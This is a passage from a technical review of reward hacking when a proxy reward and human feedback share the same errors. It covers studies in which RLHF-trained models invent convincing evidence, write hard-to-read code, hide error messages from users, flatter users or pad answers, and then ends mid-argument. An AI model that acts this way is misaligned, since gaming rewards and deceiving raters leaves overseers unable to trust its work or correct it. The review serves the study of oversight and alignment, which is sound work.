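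Direct tests of this route are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They trained a language model to write Python programs and needed a cheap substitute for human ratings. In a pilot study, their raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests and avoided complex inputs such as large integers. Wen and colleagues therefore defined the proxy as 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. A program that fails only on large integers scores 1 on this proxy and would probably pass the raters' tests too.

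The raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the proxy, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters, but only 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness. Wen and colleagues deliberately copied the raters' shortcut, but a designer who checks programs in the same hurried way could create the same overlap by accident.

### Evidence that neither source has

A human rater and a proxy reward can make the same mistake when both rely on the same incomplete evidence, even if the rater has never heard of the proxy. For example, the software assistant in Lang and colleagues' paper can hide error messages from the log that the user reads. If a proxy counts the error messages in that log, hiding them can improve both the proxy reward and the user's rating.

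Lang and colleagues proved what training on this kind of feedback can lead to. They compare the reward a person would expect from what they see of a run with the run's true reward. The difference is an overestimation error if the person expects too much and an underestimation error if they expect too little. Suppose that what happens in a run completely determines what the person sees. If training then produces a policy that falls short of the best one, the policy does at least one of two things:

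- It increases the average overestimation error, which they call deceptive inflation. Hiding error messages is an example.
- It pays a cost to reduce the average underestimation error, which they call overjustification. An assistant might fill the screen with long logs to show that it is working, for example.

A perfect reasoner who knew the exact policy and how the environment worked could calculate the expected reward without seeing any runs, and so would avoid both errors. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

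Raters sometimes lack evidence only because they judge too early. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with 200 online participants, who made decisions in marketplace scenarios with help from an AI assistant. It reports that an assistant trained on immediate feedback satisfied people while they were deciding, but that satisfaction was significantly lower among people who saw the outcome. A reward model trained on immediate ratings would miss later outcomes, and so would a new rater asked at the same moment.

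### A proxy learned from human judgements

A reward model trained on people's choices learns their consistent biases. If the people who later give feedback have similar biases, the model and the feedback will tend to favour the same answers. Researchers have looked for two such biases in particular, towards long answers and towards agreeable ones.

Studies fairly consistently find that people and automated judges both favour longer answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and language-model judgements of multilingual answers. The models chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and people favoured length slightly more. *Polyrating* (2024) estimated that length bias adds 41 points to a model's rating when people judge and 48 when language models do. The two kinds of judge differed on other qualities. Greater readability raised ratings by 11 points with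 people but lowered them by 4 with language models, while repetition lowered ratings by 4 points with people and raised them by 9 with language models. Recent judges still favour length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of an answer to a medical question was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a language model's ranking.

Longer answers can be better, so a preference for them isn't always a mistake. To separate style from content, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and changed as little else as possible. People, four reward models and three language-model judges then compared the altered answers with the plainer versions. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair.

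The reward models scored the wordier answer higher in 60.1% of pairs and the one formatted as a list higher in 89.5%. They disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, so people largely shared the preference for lists. In a sample of the models' training data, human annotators also chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Human feedback could therefore correct a reward model's bias toward jargon, but it would probably reinforce its bias toward lists.

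Bharadwaj and colleagues treated the majority human preference as correct, so their method counts a shared preference for lists as correct even when a list is the worse answer.

People's bias towards agreeable answers is smaller and more variable. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, where a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset on 23 features, then tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

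A reward model that Anthropic used for its Claude 2 assistant, trained partly on human judgements, had a similar weakness. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of several candidate answers, it picked more truthful ones if they added a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. In a direct comparison, both people and reward models usually preferred a correction to a well-written answer that confirmed a user's misconception, but sometimes preferred the confirming answer.

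*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that this pressure is limited to certain kinds of conversation. It examined three preference datasets and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results also show that similar average preferences don't establish a shared mistake. People and reward models each chose the flattering answer about half of the time, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. The language-model judges chose flattery 75% to 85% of the time, a preference that people's choices on these pairs would not reinforce overall.

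### Errors that language models share

When the proxy is a language-model judge and raters consult another language model, the overlap in their mistakes depends partly on how similar the two models' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this similarity on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

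| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 combinations, 450 of which they labelled by hand. The models' deviations from those labels were also strongly correlated.

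Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer in about 60% of the cases where both err. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes only a small part of the shared error, and using more accurate models could increase it.

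Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. A policy trained on that grader's scores would be rewarded for repeating the grader's errors.

### The dispute over baselines

How much of this agreement is surprising depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the earlier study, argues that that baseline depends on the analyst's choices.

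Question difficulty is the main example. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and two models each answer all of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly. Each model is 80% accurate, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. But if their errors are independent within each level of difficulty, both will be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of hard questions, which is 8% of all questions. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25, even though neither model's answers affect the other's and difficulty is the only shared cause of their errors.

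Jo and colleagues used a standard model from educational testing to take difficulty into account:

P(model j is correct on item i) = Φ(a_i · θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i sets how easy the item is, a_i measures how well the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns the total into a probability. Each answer to a question counts as a separate item, so the statistical model can account for especially tempting wrong answers. Including difficulty removed most of the excess correlation on Helm, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

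A second experiment showed that this result doesn't prove independence. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the method found almost no excess correlation. As they added other companies' models, excess correlation appeared among the OpenAI models. If all the models under study make the same mistake, the method can only attribute it to the question's difficulty. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement.

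They therefore couldn't tell whether the Helm models have excess correlation. The Hugging Face models, however, formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their accuracy or subject strengths. Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the agreement among them comes from common origins.

The choice of baseline affects the explanation for a shared mistake, but not the harm it does. The explanation matters for choosing a remedy, because a model with different training may avoid errors that come from shared training data but still fail on a question that is hard for everyone.

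### Raters who get help from a model

People can make up for some of the errors that language models share, but possibly fewer when a language model helps them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this in the largest study of its kind on safety-related tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan and whether factual claims were true. Nine people judged each item, three without help and three with each of two kinds of assistance. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

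Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. They were both wrong on 22.0% of the items, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors were unrelated. On the items set aside for testing, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and another model, Gemini 3 Flash. Differences in difficulty between the datasets probably explain part of both correlations, but people still seem the better second source. They corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

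In one form of assistance, Sonnet supplied up to three answers with a short rationale for each. Raters saw the answers in random order and didn't see how confident Sonnet was. In the other form, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit Gemini's answers. The table compares human accuracy with and without each form of assistance.

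| Assistance | All items | Items the model got wrong | Change on items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but assisted raters were right more often when the model was right and wrong more often when it was wrong. The share of items that both people and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%, and for people and Gemini it rose from 23% to about 29%. Human accuracy also rose with Gemini's help, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see an improvement and miss the increase in shared mistakes.

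On the deception dataset, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but also listed the right one, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one. On cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips and then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The dataset labeled the report not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's leading answer was that the agent had tried to hide its reasons. All three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unassisted raters. If a similar model had scored the report, it would have made the same mistake as the assisted raters.

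These comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that assistance caused the changes. Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't show random assignment, so different raters might account for some of the difference. The benchmark models also answered separately from the assistants, and on two of the datasets only the benchmark models could search the web. This may help explain why human accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions on one of those datasets, a set of factual questions.

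Choosing between the human answer and the model's answer brought little benefit either. A perfect choice between unassisted people and Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even the rule that did best on the test items in each case was, on average, 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone. In the safety and deception datasets, three of their methods missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have made.

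### A policy that learns to convince both

The policy can also create shared mistakes. If raters have weaknesses similar to the proxy's, behaviour that exploits the proxy may fool them too, even if the policy never received their feedback.

Wen and colleagues tested this with their programming model and with a model that answered questions about long stories. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on general human preferences and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Raters approved more of the models' work after training, but the work was hardly more accurate. The last two columns show how often raters approved the model's work on items it got wrong both before and after training.

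| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to depend more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they didn't seem to be trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, wrong answers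 misled raters far less often.

A later review of the code casts doubt on the size of these effects. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) found that the reward models never saw the stories. The question-answering model saw only a shortened version, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. So neither model could learn much about which answers were right, but the question-answering model could still learn to sound convincing. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

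The reviewers repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the story text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy, so missing text alone doesn't explain the original result.

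The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence of what can happen when neither the reward model nor the raters can properly check an answer. The reward model was not given the story, and the raters had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so both were liable to favour answers that sounded convincing. The ICLR Blogposts review corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human ratings, so it doesn't show whether raters would still approve as many wrong answers. The reviewers accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in production systems trained on users' ratings.

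## What optimisation does with an error that both sources reward

A shared error does little harm while the policy rarely produces the overrated behaviour, but training makes that behaviour more common, because it moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. Most methods for training language models limit this movement with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. They maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy, reference policy)

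The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the policy's own behaviour, of log(new probability / reference probability). The number β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* starts from the known solution to this problem:

new probability of A ∝ reference probability of A · exp(r(A)/β)

If both sources add a bonus b to the true reward of one behaviour, the bonus multiplies the odds of that behaviour by exp(b/β). If only one of two equally weighted sources adds the bonus, the average contains half of it, and the factor is exp(b/(2β)). With b = 2 and β = 0.5, the shared bonus multiplies the odds by about 55 and the unshared one by about 7.

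In the cleaning-robot example, averaging the camera proxy and the photograph scores gives 8 for cleaning, 9.5 for hiding the dirt and 0 for doing nothing. Suppose the reference policy cleans 50% of the time, does nothing 49% of the time and hides the dirt 1% of the time. The formula then gives these policies:

| β | Cleans | Hides the dirt | Average combined score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
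| Reference policy | 50% | 1% | 4.10 | 5.02 |
| 10 | 68% | 2% | 5.62 | 6.86 |
| 2 | 94% | 4% | 7.92 | 9.51 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% | 8.43 | 7.71 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 75% | 9.12 | 4.02 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 9.50 | 2.00 |

At first, training mostly makes the robot clean instead of doing nothing. Both sources rightly score cleaning higher, and the true reward nearly doubles. After that, the robot can raise its score only by hiding dirt instead of cleaning. The combined score keeps rising while the true reward falls below its starting value. If the person inspects the room, cleaning scores 9 and hiding dirt scores 6, and a weaker penalty makes the robot clean more reliably.

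*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that, in general, the true reward lost by training on a flawed reward depends on exp(error/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Halving β squares that factor, so an error that is negligible under a strong penalty can dominate when the penalty is weak.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Some systems use the reward without any further training. They generate many answers and return the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling. Suppose a source scores each candidate as

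score = Q + C + U

where Q is the candidate's true quality, C is an error that every source makes and U is the source's own error. All three are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so the score has variance 3. When independent normal variables add up to a high total, each one's expected contribution is proportional to its variance. One third of the top candidate's expected excess over the average score therefore comes from the shared error.

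Averaging two sources halves the variance of their own errors but leaves the shared error C unchanged. The total variance is 2.5, so C accounts for 1/2.5 = 0.4 of the excess. With n sources, C's share is 1/(2 + 1/n), which approaches one half. The table gives the expected values for the best of 100 candidates.

| Sources averaged | Top score | Quality | Shared error | Own errors | Share due to shared error |
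|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 0.4 |
| Unlimited | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 1/2 |

Combining the sources raises the expected quality of the chosen candidate from 1.45 to 1.77. But it also raises the candidate's shared error by the same amount, because removing the independent noise makes selection depend more on everything the sources have in common. Without the shared error, quality would approach 2.51.

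*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same proportional split for a single source with random error. If this were the only effect, true reward would rise with the proxy however hard one optimised, but in the paper's experiments it eventually fell.

The normal model still describes some real training well. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A formula based on choosing among independent normal variables explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true reward gained. In this model, the useful amount of divergence from the reference policy grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles it. However, the labels came from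 the true reward itself, and more labels with the same bias would not justify moving further from the reference policy.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved that, for errors with similarly thin tails, the expected overestimate of the best of K candidates is at most √(2v · log K), apart from any constant offset, where v is the variance of the averaged error. They also tested five automated judges on grade-school mathematics problems, using 32 answers per problem written by a small language model. Averaging all five judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. It still succeeded on only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct candidate. No other way of combining the scores that they tested was reliably better than averaging.

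### Rare, large errors

Very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that both sources are exact except on one candidate in 1,000, which they overrate by 20 points. A set of 100 candidates usually contains none of these, and the chosen candidate's expected quality is 2.27. Widening the search to 1,000 candidates gives a 63% chance of including at least one, in which case an overrated candidate is chosen, and expected quality drops to 1.37.

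Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the extreme case of heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. They proved that if the error is independent of quality and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in quality at all, because a very high score is almost always due to an enormous error. A KL penalty doesn't rule this out, because a policy can get a huge average reward by very occasionally producing an enormously overrated answer, which barely increases the divergence.

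If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, expected quality instead keeps growing, provided that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. For example, a source might be unbiased at every level of quality but make errors only on mediocre answers. The highest scores would then go to mediocre answers, even with light tails. The robot's sources don't meet the independence condition either, since they can't detect what makes hiding bad and therefore overrate it.

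### Ensembles of reward models

The early evidence on combining flawed rewards comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who built ensembles of five reward models. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. One kind of ensemble combined models with different pretraining, and the other combined models that differed only in fine-tuning.

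The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the starting policy. These results are for the largest ensemble members, with their scores averaged.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

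Taking the median or the minimum, or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, gave broadly similar results.

Different pretraining helped because models pretrained differently shared fewer errors. When a single model chose the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21. The rise was 1.96 when measured by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when measured by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under models with different pretraining. An error common to all 25 models would still count as a gain in this comparison.

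Reinforcement learning moved the policy further than selection and exposed more of these errors. With the smallest reward models on summaries, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the average score the larger model gave to policies trained on a single reward model from −0.40 to −1.78. For policies trained on an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, the score fell from −0.37 to −0.82.

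Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviour that every member rewarded:

- The share of dialogue answers containing a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its members trained against singly.
- Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

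Lists were about equally common among the preferred and rejected answers in the dialogue data, so the raters' choices don't explain the rise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy's answers far from the preference data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. A larger reward model trained on the same data may have some of the same errors, which would make the win rates too high. A separate language model used as a judge found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

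A panel of models from different developers can also share a mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the panel consisted of the model in training and three fixed models from other families. The model in training still found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the panel endorsed even when the answers were wrong.

A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* explains this pattern. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from one distribution, for example by repeating a training run, and averages them. Let r̄ be the mean reward over that distribution. As n grows, the true reward of a policy trained on the average approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This holds whether or not r̄ is biased, and the earlier result for unbiased rewards is the case where r̄ equals the true reward. If every training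 run tends to produce a model that overrates lists, r̄ overrates them too, and enlarging the ensemble brings the policy's true reward closer to that of a policy that exploits this preference.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards, and its guarantee can be very loose when the KL penalty is weak. The gap also depends on a constant that can be as large as exp(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest absolute reward. For rewards between −1 and 1, that limit is about 7 when β is 1 but nearly 5 billion when β is 0.1. The paper includes no experiments with ensembles.

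### From several reward models to a person and a proxy

These experiments and the theorem concern several reward models, not a person and a proxy. The theorem assumes many sources drawn from one distribution, but these are only two sources, and of different kinds. It does not guarantee that averaging two sources will work well, even if their biases cancel on average.

The formula for the regularised optimum and the split in the selection example also apply to a person and a proxy, because they hold for any scores that a designer averages. The unanimity argument applies to this case too.

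The measured win rates and the rise in lists don't carry over to a proxy combined with human feedback. A person's errors may overlap less with a proxy's than two reward models' errors do with each other. Shi and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared people with language models. People can also judge new outputs during training, and may object once half the answers have turned into lists. But if the developer collects human feedback once and trains a reward model on it, the combination is in effect two reward models, and training can push the policy into behaviour that no person has judged.

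### How far staying near the reference policy helps

A penalty for leaving the reference policy can limit the damage without anyone knowing what the error is. *Correlated Proxies* shows how strong the penalty should be, based on how well the proxy works for ordinary behaviour. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The paper proves that

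(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and each σ is a reward's standard deviation under that policy. The χ² divergence is the average of (new probability / reference probability) − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. Maximising the right-hand side means maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ².

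The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL does. Suppose a policy does something half the time that the reference policy does 1% of the time. The KL divergence is 1.6 and the χ² divergence is about 24. If the reference policy does it only 0.01% of the time, KL rises to 3.9 and χ² to about 2,500.

For the robot, the combined score correlates at 0.98 with the true reward under the reference policy, yet without a penalty the robot always hides the dirt. With the theorem's penalty weight of 0.78, the best policy cleans about 96% of the time and hides the dirt about 4% of the time. The bound guarantees an average true reward of at least 9.04, and the policy's actual average is 9.69.

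*Correlated Proxies* tested several such penalties on realistic tasks. The chatbot experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward.

| Average true reward | No penalty | Reference policy | Best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −29.57 | −12.26 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
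| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | not tested |

The best penalty prevented the collapse in every task. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about a fifth in the lockdown task. The researchers picked the best penalty weight by measuring the true reward, which a designer normally can't do.

The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In the insulin task, penalising changes in the choice of action gave no improvement over the reference policy, because slightly smaller doses at each step added up to very different blood glucose levels. Penalising changes in how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action worked much better. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are the same.

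A shared mistake can also mislead a designer choosing the penalty. Suppose the designer estimates ρ by comparing the camera proxy with the photograph scores. The two have a correlation of 0.9997 under the reference policy because both overrate hiding the dirt. The formula then gives a penalty weight of about 0.10 instead of 0.78, and the best policy under that penalty hides the dirt every time.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with a given ρ. Their bound is tighter, and for the robot policy that earns 9.69 it guarantees the full 9.69. In five test environments, their method also achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier one, but it still needs a value for ρ. Both guarantees apply only to policies that keep to states and actions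 that sometimes occur under the reference policy, because the correlation gives no information about any others.

Staying close to the reference policy also helps little when that policy already makes the mistake. If the robot starts out hiding the dirt half the time, cleaning a quarter of the time and doing nothing a quarter of the time, the correlation is only 0.39. The formula then gives a strong penalty, which keeps the robot near a policy that often hides dirt.

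Another way to limit the movement is to stop training early. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write stories, using the same model as the proxy grader and a much stronger model as a stand-in for a human expert. The expert's scores rose, then fell within a few hundred steps. Even when stopped at the best checkpoint, training on the proxy's scores achieved only 8% of the improvement that training on the expert's scores did. For a stronger model writing research plans, the figure was 39%. The correlation between proxy and expert scores fell during training, and the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive. Ye and Benton needed the expert's scores to find the stopping point, and an expert who shared the proxy's error would have let training continue.

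## Why agreement between the sources cannot reveal the error

A designer who has only a proxy reward and human feedback might hope that enough data will eventually expose an error they share. It won't if the error is the same in both. Suppose each source reports r\* + b plus independent noise, where b is a bias common to both. Two descriptions of the world then fit the reports:

- The true reward is r\*, and both sources have the bias b.
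- The true reward is r\* + b, and neither source is biased.

Any set of reports is equally probable under both descriptions, because the reports depend only on the sum r\* + b. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data, if biased) / P(data, if unbiased) = odds before the data × 1

More data of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the sum of the true reward and the shared error, but no information about how much of that sum is error. This is called an identification problem.

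Suppose the camera proxy and the person with the photograph both score cleaning at 8, hiding the dirt at 10 and doing nothing at 0. These scores fit true rewards of 10, 2 and 0 with errors of −2, 8 and 0. They fit equally well with true rewards of 8, 10 and 0 and no errors. A designer who considers only these two descriptions and starts 90% sure of the first will still be 90% sure after a million photographs. Adding raters doesn't help if they have the same bias, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters who work under the same conditions may well share one.

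If the sources have different biases, comparing them reveals only the difference between those biases. In the original example, the proxy scores hiding at 10 and the person scores it at 9, so at least one of them is wrong. But their errors could be 8 and 7, or 1 and 0.

### What the argument assumes

One objection is that a learner should prefer the simpler description. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this idea for a learner that sees only a person's behaviour. The paper describes the person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. For example, a person who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimises its negative.

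Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve this. The simplest descriptions that fit include absurd ones, such as one in which the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. A reasonable description is also about as complex as one with the opposite reward. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they err, which it can't get from observation alone. In the robot example, preferring the simpler description would lead to the wrong answer, because "no bias" is simpler than "a bias towards hidden dirt".

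The identification argument also assumes that the designer doesn't know the form of the bias. A designer who knows that length has no effect on true quality can use the scores to estimate how many points both sources add for every 100 words, then subtract them. Like correcting the camera's known 8-point error, this requires information that isn't in the scores.

The argument also assumes that the bias is the same wherever the reports come from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that observe a false reward in some states. It notes that, without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no false rewards from one in which all the rewards are false in a consistent way. An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence instead of as the goal can still perform almost as badly as possible in one class of simple environments with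 at most two corrupted states.

The agent does better if it can learn about each state from several places. If at most q places give false reports, it can work out a state's true reward from reports by more than 2q places, because most of them must be true. One place known to be reliable is also enough. If at most one of two sources can be wrong, their agreement proves that both are right. When the sources share a mistake, both are wrong, so that limit doesn't hold and their agreement no longer proves anything. The paper considers such limits natural for faulty sensors and suggests that human misjudgements need different assumptions. A person can carry the same bias from one place to the next.

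The last premise is that every observation comes from the two sources. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether a user's bias can be identified from behaviour at all, and turns to active intervention. It adapts reward poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a learner's rewards, into a tool for finding out what people prefer. How someone responds to a deliberate change can provide information that additional passive observation does not.

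Another way to look for a shared error is to examine more of the same item. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compares four language-model systems that look for financial thresholds in the loan conditions described in companies' annual reports. Other language models then read a sample of the full reports. They found a threshold in 138 of 140 reports where all four systems had found one, and in 16 of 220 where all four had found none.

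The systems had not overlooked a clause in the material they were given in any of those 16 cases, so asking them to reread it would probably not have helped. After adjusting for the sampling, the paper estimates that about 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong, or about 1% under a narrower definition of a threshold. Neither figure would include any error that the outside readers shared with the four systems.

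### Looking for trouble where signals conflict

Disagreement does show that at least one signal is wrong, so some methods use it to decide which cases a person should check. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, developed one for language models. It compares the proxy reward with the base policy, which is the model before training on that reward, and not with human feedback. For each answer to a prompt, they calculate a conflict score:

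conflict = |standardised proxy reward − standardised log-probability under the base policy|

Standardising means subtracting the average over the sampled answers to that prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. An answer has a high score if the proxy rates it highly but the model rarely gives it, or the reverse. A second measure compares how the two rank all the answers:

rank agreement = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

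The method samples several answers per prompt and selects prompts with low rank agreement and a high average conflict score. A human or other trusted judge evaluates the answers to those prompts. The method then retrains the reward model on these judgements and uses it to train the policy.

In the safety experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the base policy and the reward model on different categories of harm, with one in common. Their main score measures harmfulness, so lower is better. Training on the original proxy gave 3.92, correcting the proxy with randomly chosen answers gave −0.64, and correcting it with the same number of high-conflict answers gave −2.90. In a separate experiment on helpfulness, where higher is better, the corresponding scores were −2.32, 1.03 and 3.36. A strong reward model, rather than people, supplied the corrections and also scored the results, which may have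 favoured the corrected policies. But corrections from GPT-4o led to similar scores.

Conflict was therefore a good guide to where corrections would help. But Liu and colleagues also claim that training "poses minimal risk of introducing additional harmful behavior" where the proxy and a strong base policy agree. A shared mistake makes this claim false, as a calculation for the cleaning robot shows. The table gives conflict scores for two base policies, counting each behaviour as one sampled answer. The first policy cleans 50% of the time, hides the dirt 1% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The second cleans 25% of the time and hides the dirt 50% of the time.

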